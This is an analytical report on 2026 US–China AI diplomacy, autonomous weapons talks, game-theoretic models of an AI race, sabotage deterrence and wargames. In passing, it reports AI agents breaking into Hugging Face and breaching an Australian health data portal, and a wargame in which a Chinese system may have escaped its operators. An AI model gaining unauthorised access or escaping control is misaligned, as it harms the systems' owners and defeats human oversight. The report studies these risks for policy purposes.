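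The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

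The conference compromised on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of government experts now has two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, called the outcome a missed opportunity.

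The new mandate is progress, since the experts had previously agreed only on elements of a possible instrument. But the countries that blocked negotiations in 2026 can also block a binding protocol in 2028. The Red Cross points out that 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October. Those states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without the consensus rule, but it would not bind any military power that refused to join.

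### Why human control over force leaves capability alone

Even a strict protocol on autonomous weapons would restrict what a weapon does, not how capable an AI model may be. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI at all. The protocol could ban a simple gun that fires at anything its sensors detect and still allow a frontier model that plans a whole military campaign for human commanders.

Before an air strike, analysts study images, pick out possible targets and estimate how many civilians are nearby. Planners choose the weapons and the time, and a commander approves the plan. A promise that a human will decide on the use of force covers the commander's approval. A state can keep this promise while handing most of the earlier work to AI, and it has every reason to want the best model it can get for that work. The promise also does not cover using AI to search enemy networks for weaknesses,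 design new weapons or build the next model, because none of these is a decision to use force.

Better models can also weaken human control in practice. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. He warned that commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions belong to humans. An officer with two minutes to decide will probably approve the plan of a system that has been right in every exercise. The promise of human control is still worth having, because a machine's mistake could cost many lives or widen a war, though Liao admits that researchers have few concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start a war.

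### The United States and China, from Woodside to Beijing

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. President Xi Jinping seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI, according to a May 2026 report in the Los Angeles Times. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to follow up.

Four people who attended the Geneva meeting told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, later said that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The United States was ahead and was already restricting China's access to advanced chips, so if both sides had stopped at that point, China would have stayed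 behind.

Sullivan also thought that Chinese leaders believed less than Americans did in artificial general intelligence, and so found talk of losing control of it abstract. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, said that the Chinese government sees several races and concentrates on using AI in factories, robots and the rest of the economy. But Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, argued that China had not fallen behind by choice. He pointed out that leading Chinese developers openly complain of having too little computing power.

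The disagreement matters for any future limit on capability. If China is not trying to build general intelligence, a cap on the largest training runs would barely affect it and would mainly restrain American companies. If it is trying but lacks chips, the same cap would look like a way to keep it in second place. Americans also fear agreeing to unfavorable terms. Many in Washington believe that China got terms that put American companies at a disadvantage when it joined the World Trade Organization, and again in cybersecurity talks under President Obama.

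Biden and Xi reached one agreement on military AI, in Peru in November 2024. According to the White House's published wording, the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of the agreement as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Under the White House wording, AI could still help to interpret a missile warning or suggest a response, as long as a human decided whether to launch. Sullivan valued the agreement mostly as proof that the two countries could agree on anything about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested.

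When Xi met Trump in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, he listed AI among the subjects the two countries could work together on, alongside telecom fraud and infectious diseases. It was unclear how the White House responded, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025).

Attitudes in Washington changed in the spring of 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at breaking into computer systems that officials and companies saw it as a cyberweapon. The model also alarmed Beijing, and before Trump's visit there in May, officials quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that American policymakers still gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

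### The September channel

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House said the United States and China had set up a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and had agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That same week, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

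According to the White House, both sides had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The difference is harmless in itself, but in an agreement on capability, the two governments couldn't write a useful limit on "super intelligence" if one used the term for ordinary chatbots and the other for systems far beyond human ability.

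Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, suggested the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The incident channel will need much more detail. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the American government, asked several specialists how it might work. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who specialises in China, said one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

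US federal law doesn't yet meet the first of these conditions. State laws only partly fill the gap, since California's reporting duty may not cover even the intrusion into Hugging Face. If a laboratory doesn't have to tell its own government what happened, the government may have nothing to pass on.

The specialists also focused on different incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. A government has much more reason to report an accident than an attack it intended. The channel connects only Washington and Beijing, but incidents can also harm other countries. Australia, for example, said that an OpenAI agent had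 breached a government health data portal.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was their third meeting of the year, and the first two had produced agreements to improve communication on AI risks, according to Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips.

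The next day on television, Bessent described the most specific result on AI. He said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he then spoke only of "major" military actions and operations. The first, broader promise might cover an air-defence system that fires at an incoming missile, while the second might leave thousands of small drone attacks to software. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean choosing the target or just pressing a button.

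No agreed text settles these questions, because the understanding appears in none of the written statements released after the talks, as VOA noted. By 20 November, the American government had still not published its own account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Human control of AI covers more than a human decision before an attack, but Xi attached no rule to it.

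Bessent did not expect the understanding to affect the race. He said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. He had every reason to make the agreement sound important, so his view that it would not affect the race is more convincing than his description of the agreement. In the same week, his government's diplomats in Geneva were helping block negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The Trump administration will evidently make Xi a general promise of human control, but it won't accept a legal duty that defines what the promise means.

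At the Shenzhen summit, Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he called for care with it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's position, but the two leaders are closer on the race itself. In his reported remarks, Xi asked for dialogue, safety and human control but did not offer to slow AI development. In Washington, he had called on both countries to use their strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. China's government also opposed the new chip restrictions, the only American measure that week aimed at slowing China's progress.

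Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". He gave no details of what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Because nobody has defined them, they are the only item from Shenzhen that could still become a limit on capability. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters reported tariffs as the main unfinished business for that meeting.

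### What a hotline can do while the race goes on

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead entered the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese engineers would have seen an attack coming from American servers, and their government would have had to guess whether Washington had ordered it. An early call from American officials to explain what had happened and offer technical help in stopping the agents could have prevented retaliation. This is the best reason to build the channel, and it applies even if neither country slows down. Fast-moving competitors may need the channel more because they are more likely to have accidents.

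To build the channel, officials would have to agree on what counts as an incident, find people who understand the systems and learn whom to call. This work could also be useful later, because a limit on capability would need similar definitions and contacts. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested that the two countries begin by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said such talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

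But McGuire also thought that September's modest results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. An incident channel doesn't change this, because it doesn't reduce what a country would gain by being the first to reach a decisive capability.

Secrecy is another problem, because a government that reports an accident may reveal what its most advanced system can do. It therefore has the most reason to stay silent about the systems that matter most. Triolo said that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A political crisis could also close the channel. China cancelled several military dialogues with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

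So far, there is little evidence that small agreements lead to larger ones. The agreement in Peru was supposed to lead to others, but the two governments did not seriously discuss an emergency channel again until about eighteen months later, when the shock of Mythos prompted them to. Since then, they have met more often and talked more about AI, but the United States has also tightened its chip restrictions. The channel could well stop an accident from turning into a conflict, which is enough to justify it. But the talks have not yet led either government to agree to build less capable AI or to build it more slowly.

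## What formal models of the race predict

People who doubt that the United States and China could agree to slow AI development often argue that keeping such an agreement would be too risky for either government. Researchers can test this claim with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A model reduces the race to a few players, choices and payoffs. It can't forecast what Trump or Xi will do, and modellers pick most of the numbers themselves, but it shows which assumptions lead to racing and which to restraint.

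### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and security dilemma

Suppose two states can each hurry towards a decisive AI system or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by hurrying whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. A promise to hold back is then worth very little, because each state gains by breaking its promise even if it is sure the other will keep theirs.

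A more hopeful model is the stag hunt, also called a trust game or trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other helps, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry. In this kind of AI race, each state wants to hold back as long as its rival does, and hurries only because it fears that the rival will. Both states holding back and both hurrying are the game's two equilibria, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone.

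A security dilemma is one source of that fear. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours may not be able to tell defence from preparation for attack, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. AI is prone to this problem because a model that finds weaknesses in a country's own networks, so that engineers can repair them, can find weaknesses in a rival's just as well.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the incentive to break an agreement would be too strong. He wrote in 2024 that a state only months behind could be left behind permanently, so any arms control arrangement would be very unstable if the race were close. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him and disagrees. Who is right depends largely on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing, and on how much of the danger a state can avoid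 by holding back.

### Why a close race is dangerous

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and an upper limit, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

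Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can gain at most one point by giving up safety, so the upper limit on capability determines how much skill matters compared with that gain.

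The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when the upper limit is 2.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does knowing where the teams stand. A leading team that can see a rival just behind cuts safety to stay ahead, because a small cut may decide the race. With full information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 therefore gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Teams that don't know where they stand are more careful, because a cut in safety may turn out to be unnecessary or useless.

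When enmity is low and skill matters little, however, teams that know all the capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. The general result still complicates diplomacy, because an inspection that builds trust may also reveal to two rivals how close their capabilities are. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy, in turn, can make agreements harder to reach.

In the earlier model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. It calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. When the outcome of research depends heavily on luck, a state gains very little by cutting corners on safety, so it stays careful. When a race is highly decisive and the rivals are bitter enemies, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than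 secrecy, as in the earlier model. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer than secrecy, because rivals who discover that their capabilities are far apart compete less hard.

One of their historical examples is the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. This shows how a false belief can drive a race, but it doesn't test the model well, because the main danger was nuclear war rather than an accident caused by hurried research.

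The atomic bomb fits better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed, and the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily and kept the work secret. AI may have become more decisive in the same way, since developers now expect more computing power to produce a better model.

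### When a rule against unsafe development helps

Safety rules don't help in every race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whichever behaviour is most successful. Safe developers bear extra costs and work more slowly than unsafe ones, who risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Others start safely, then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

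If the final prize is close and much larger than the income earned along the way, the result depends on how likely a setback is and how much speed an unsafe developer gains. Suppose it works 1.5 times as fast:

- Above a 78 per cent chance of a setback, developers choose safety without a rule, and regulation changes nothing.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, all of them would do better if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Here regulation helps.
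- Below 33 per cent, the developers are better off taking the risk, and regulation reduces their gains.

When the prize is far away, safe developers do much better, because developers then care about steady income and may lose it if they are caught cutting corners. In the model, such a race can even favour more risk-taking if setbacks are unlikely.

The 33 per cent line is too permissive when the risk is a catastrophe. In the basic model, an unsafe developer can lose only its own gains. Han and colleagues report that the results hold if the setback also harms the other developers, but a disaster that kills millions of bystanders would do far more harm than wiping out any developer's gains. They measure social welfare as the average benefit to developers, which leaves out bystanders. The model is more convincing on timing, since a rule that works well while developers depend on product income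 may fail once they believe the prize is close.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, put the dispute into a single comparison. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c, which stands for dangers such as loss of control or war. A careful country has a chance x of beating one that accelerates, and x is below one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

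(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

For example, suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the careful country has a 25 per cent chance of winning. The left side is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. If the shared cost is below 2, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is above 2, the race becomes a coordination game, in which both countries prefer to be careful together and neither gains by accelerating alone.

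But mutual acceleration also remains stable in this model, however large c is. Once one country accelerates, both suffer c, so the other can't reduce the danger by staying careful and would only lower its chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result with a different model, in which players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. By contrast, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

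The LessWrong post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, compares building a superintelligence with not building one. If the rival holds back, a state that builds alone either wins or loses control of its system. Building is a bad bet if the chance of losing control is above

W / (W + D),

where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad the disaster would be, both measured from a world in which nobody builds. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance is enough to make the race a stag hunt. At 99 times, 1 per cent is enough. This answers writers who think that a treaty makes sense only if doom is more likely than not, which would be true only if disaster were no worse than victory is good.

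The post's formula omits the cost of losing to the rival because it assumes the rival is holding back. In practice, a government can't be sure of that. The more it fears defeat, the more certain it must be of the rival's restraint before it stops. Aschenbrenner's worry therefore still applies even if he has described the wrong game.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the usual case for a US race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If China's leaders also expect that advantage, they have a strong reason to attack before the United States finishes. The paper argues that a race would also make loss of control more likely and undermine liberal democracy. It concludes that the race is a trust dilemma and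 that cooperation is the better strategy.

A supporter of racing can avoid this conclusion by assuming the advantage would be modest, but then there is less reason to race. The argument is weaker in moving from "cooperation would be better" to "cooperation is available", because two rational states in a trust dilemma can still end up racing.

### When a pause is in a state's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control must be before two self-interested states would pause. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. There is reason to check the work, because two of the seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The intermediate steps in the appendix contain slips, but the final threshold formulas follow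 from the assumed payoffs.

Each state either races or pauses. The model has five variables:

- Δ is the leader's capability advantage. It is 0 for equal rivals.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 0 the loser does as well as the winner, and at 1 the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost to both states of losing control, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is high, a lead in capability counts for less.
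- s is the chance that the winner's system is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, which means a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

A state that loses safely receives 1 − W. The variables can produce four strategic outcomes.

| Outcome | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to; otherwise both race |
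| Preemption | Both race, and no other outcome is stable |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

Two thresholds for each state determine which outcome applies. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures how much racing helps. If its rival is pausing, a state does best to pause as well when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1.

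If its rival is racing, it does best to pause alone when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

Q is 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)) for the leader and 1 minus that for the laggard, where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72.

In a winner-takes-all race between two equal rivals, with Q at 0.5, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, each state has an even chance of a safe win if both pause, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent, but it then faces the 15 per cent risk. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls to 0.5 when C is about 1.59. If C is higher than that, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

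Pausing alone is much harder to justify and makes sense only if C is above about 8.86. A state that pauses while its rival races has only an 18 per cent chance of winning, and it still suffers if the rival loses control.

| Equal rivals, W = 1, s = 0.85 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a lone racer wins | 82% | 68% |
| Mutual pausing is stable above | C = 1.59 | C = 0.76 |
| Pausing alone is rational above | C = 8.86 | C = 2.16 |

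Greater uncertainty lowers both thresholds because racing then does less to secure victory. A smaller winner's advantage also lowers them. With σ at 0.1, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 brings the thresholds down to about 0.81 and 5.91.

Between the two thresholds, each state's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. Under the model's payoffs with σ at 0.1, a state that considers losing control twice as bad as winning is good should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will. If it considers losing control five times as bad, it needs to be only about 20 per cent sure. Better verification and a greater fear of catastrophe can therefore partly substitute for each other.

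A mutual pause is harder to agree on when one rival is ahead. If Δ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both choose the same policy. The laggard will then join a pause only if C is above about 3.56, compared with 1.59 when the rivals are equal. If C is 2, the leader pauses but the laggard races. This fits Sullivan's account of the Geneva talks, where he thought the Chinese saw American proposals for limits as a trap. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a wide gap made a race more dangerous between bitter enemies but safer between milder rivals.

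The numbers depend heavily on the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers whose answers differ widely. At 5 per cent, which is closer to the median forecasts of human extinction the paper mentions, equal rivals would need a C of about 2.93 for a stable mutual pause.

A bigger problem is that a "pause" in the model resembles slow, careful development more than a moratorium. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. Under a real halt, nobody would win, and a state that secretly broke it would have no competitor. If both states valued the halt midway between winning and losing, and a state that cheated were certain to build superintelligence, the threshold would rise from 1.59 to about 2.33. The main result still holds, but a true moratorium would require states to fear catastrophe more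 than the published figure implies.

The paper also argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, so a pause may be closer than people think. Some of its evidence is now weaker, including President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025, and the Bletchley summit, whose successors shifted towards growth.

### What a rule on applications would change

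None of these models includes a law on AI products or uses, so the effect of one has to be inferred from their variables. Such a law would mostly change the income that developers earn during the race and would have little effect on the prize at the end.

A rule on medical devices doesn't affect the winner's advantage. A treaty that required human control of weapons might reduce it slightly, by limiting what the winner could do with its system. But the winner would have to comply even after gaining a decisive advantage, when the loser could no longer enforce the treaty. A rival that doubts the winner would comply will treat the advantage as unchanged.

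A use-based rule also does little to make racing safer, because the most dangerous work can happen before anyone offers a product. If the rule required companies to report frightening incidents, it might raise governments' estimate of C. It could also change the capability gap by reducing one country's investment, but that would encourage restraint only if that country were the leader.

The rule has most effect on income along the way. Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in which countries earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Careful development is stable if its extra income outweighs the temptation to hurry. Suppose that, in the round when AGI arrives, a country gains 1 unit from having hurried, after subtracting the risk. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, careful development must earn about 0.11 units more per round than hurrying.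 It must earn 1 unit more if the chance is 50 per cent, and 9 units more if it is 90 per cent.

A rule on applications could therefore do some good while AGI seems distant, especially if it let only carefully developed models into profitable markets. A rule that burdened careful and careless developers equally would not reward care. The effect of any such rule weakens as governments come to believe that the decisive system is near, and it disappears for a state project that sells nothing.

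### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If states can't trust one another to hold back, they might instead threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes this and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival reaching for AI dominance could spy on the project, secretly interfere with its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres, or finally bomb them. If every state expected this response, none would try to win outright.

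The threat of sabotage could deter states from racing even if sabotage often failed. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a lone racer beats an equal rival 82 per cent of the time when σ is 0.1. If the danger of sabotage cut this to 60 per cent, a mutual pause would be stable with C above about 0.11, instead of 1.59. Large data centres are also expensive and hard to hide.

But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes, so the saboteur must know how close the rival is. A laboratory may use its most capable model only internally, and its government may not know everything the model can do. Destroying a building would also only delay the rival if the research or copies of the weights survive.

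The threat may also start the war it is supposed to prevent. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research on arms programmes which found that the estimated time to completion predicted preventive war better than the existence of a programme did. A government that thinks its rival is weeks from success has the most reason to strike and the least time to check its intelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. They cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's reply to the proposal, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), and a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack.

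Sabotage might discourage an open rush to build superintelligence in a few enormous data centres. It would work much less well in a race of small steps, where no single training run is clearly the one to stop. Governments would also need to agree in advance on what justified an attack, which is nearly as hard as agreeing on a limit.

### The case against racing alone

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is not in even the racer's interest. They present the usual view as a prisoner's dilemma and dispute its payoffs. In their view, racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and leaves less time for safety research to succeed. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser, which would make W, the value of winning, smaller than supporters of racing assume.

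Their most important objection is that a payoff table treats China's choice as separate from America's, when a visible American sprint gives China a reason to sprint too. If the United States races to avoid second place and thereby turns a cautious rival into a committed one, it may gain no lead and face greater danger. The objection is much weaker if China is already racing as fast as its chip supply allows.

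Both men also helped write *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and Dung is one of Roussel's co-authors, so these papers' agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

### What the models assume away

Most of these models treat a country as one rational player. Roussel and colleagues note that American parties compete in a four-year election cycle, which can reward decisions that harm the country later. If a pause served the national interest, a president might still reject it because an opponent would call it surrender. Companies have their own reasons to continue development, and they employ many of the experts who advise the government on how dangerous their systems are.

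Two-player models also leave out other states and competing laboratories. In Armstrong's model, extra teams usually increase the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if the losers' unsafe tests can also cause a disaster, each state's own caution protects it less, so each invests less in safety. If Washington and Beijing agreed to pause, a third country might also get its first real chance of winning.

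Most of the models let each player decide only once, whereas real governments can pause for six months, watch their rival and then change course. Repeated decisions usually help cooperation, because a player who cheats can expect punishment later. But if the first superintelligence decides the race permanently, the winner need not fear a later round. The race also may not end with one winner. According to Abraham and colleagues, a laggard may benefit from the leader's work, and if copying is cheap enough, a state might prefer to come second.

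Roussel's and Abraham's models also assume that both governments agree on the danger. Suppose two equal rivals are in a winner-take-all race, with σ at 0.1. One government thinks losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good, and the other thinks it would be equally bad. The second government races because its estimate of 1 is below 1.59. The first would pause if the other did, but its estimate of 3 is below the 8.86 needed for it to pause alone, so it races too. One sceptical government is therefore enough to prevent a pause, even if the other is right about the danger.

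## Wargames, simulated choices and opinion surveys

In a formal model, each government has a fixed estimate of how bad it would be to lose control of AI, but real officials have to form that estimate themselves, usually in a hurry and from incomplete reports. Wargames, in which people play the decision-makers in an invented crisis, give some idea of how they might do it. Researchers have also put race-like dilemmas to language models, and pollsters have asked Americans whether AI is developing too fast.

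### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of AI powerful enough to transform the world. Four or more teams each run a government or a technology company. In one session they were the United States, China, Tencent and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Teams can act openly or in secret, and a moderator decides the outcome of their moves.

People who have run the game describe several recurring patterns. The companies usually race each other while stressing safety to governments. Cyber operations are common, especially for spying. Cooperation is hard to achieve, and players tend to fall behind events unless they control the rate of progress or invest early in anticipating what comes next.

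In the wargames, several teams also often reach transformative AI at about the same time, so no single team wins. If that happened in reality, it would shrink the advantage of finishing first and make a pause easier to agree on. But the designers' rules determine how fast technology advances and how much a team can steal, so the result may depend more on the rules than on the players.

A wargame's results also depend on the moderator's judgement. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make the world's most advanced chips. It is useful to know that informed people chose a chip embargo so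 quickly, but the higher odds of an invasion are only the moderator's opinion.

The game's creators want it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks as well as to explore possible futures, and they built it to resemble a race, so players can be expected to race. Designers can also produce the opposite result. Some tabletop exercises on AI futures start with an American government that is unusually worried about AI and leads an international pause. In another version, China has those worries instead. Such exercises can reveal problems in carrying out a pause, but not whether either government would want one.

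### American officials and a Chinese breakthrough

RAND runs a series called "Day After AGI", in which players act as senior American officials advising the president. Rich Girven, describing the series for RAND, counted 52 runs of nine different scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average is about 13 players per run. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

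The scenario closest to a capability race is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Players first learn from American intelligence that China's Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the group has to recommend a course of action.

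In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They often proposed more capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have had to bypass the government's usual procedures.

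Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or obstructing China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. This is roughly what Roussel and colleagues would predict, since in their model a government that fears disaster enough does better to pause. But six discussions can't show whether players' concerns shaped their policy preferences or the reverse. A player who already favoured a deal with China may have stressed the dangers that supported it. An experiment could test whether concern about risk changes recommendations by giving similar groups the same crisis but different briefings about the risk.

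In Cyber Surprise, which RAND also ran six times, China has built an AI system that finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and American spies start losing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, as well as Taiwan. The evidence points to Beijing, but the system might have escaped its operators' control, or someone else might be exploiting the confusion.

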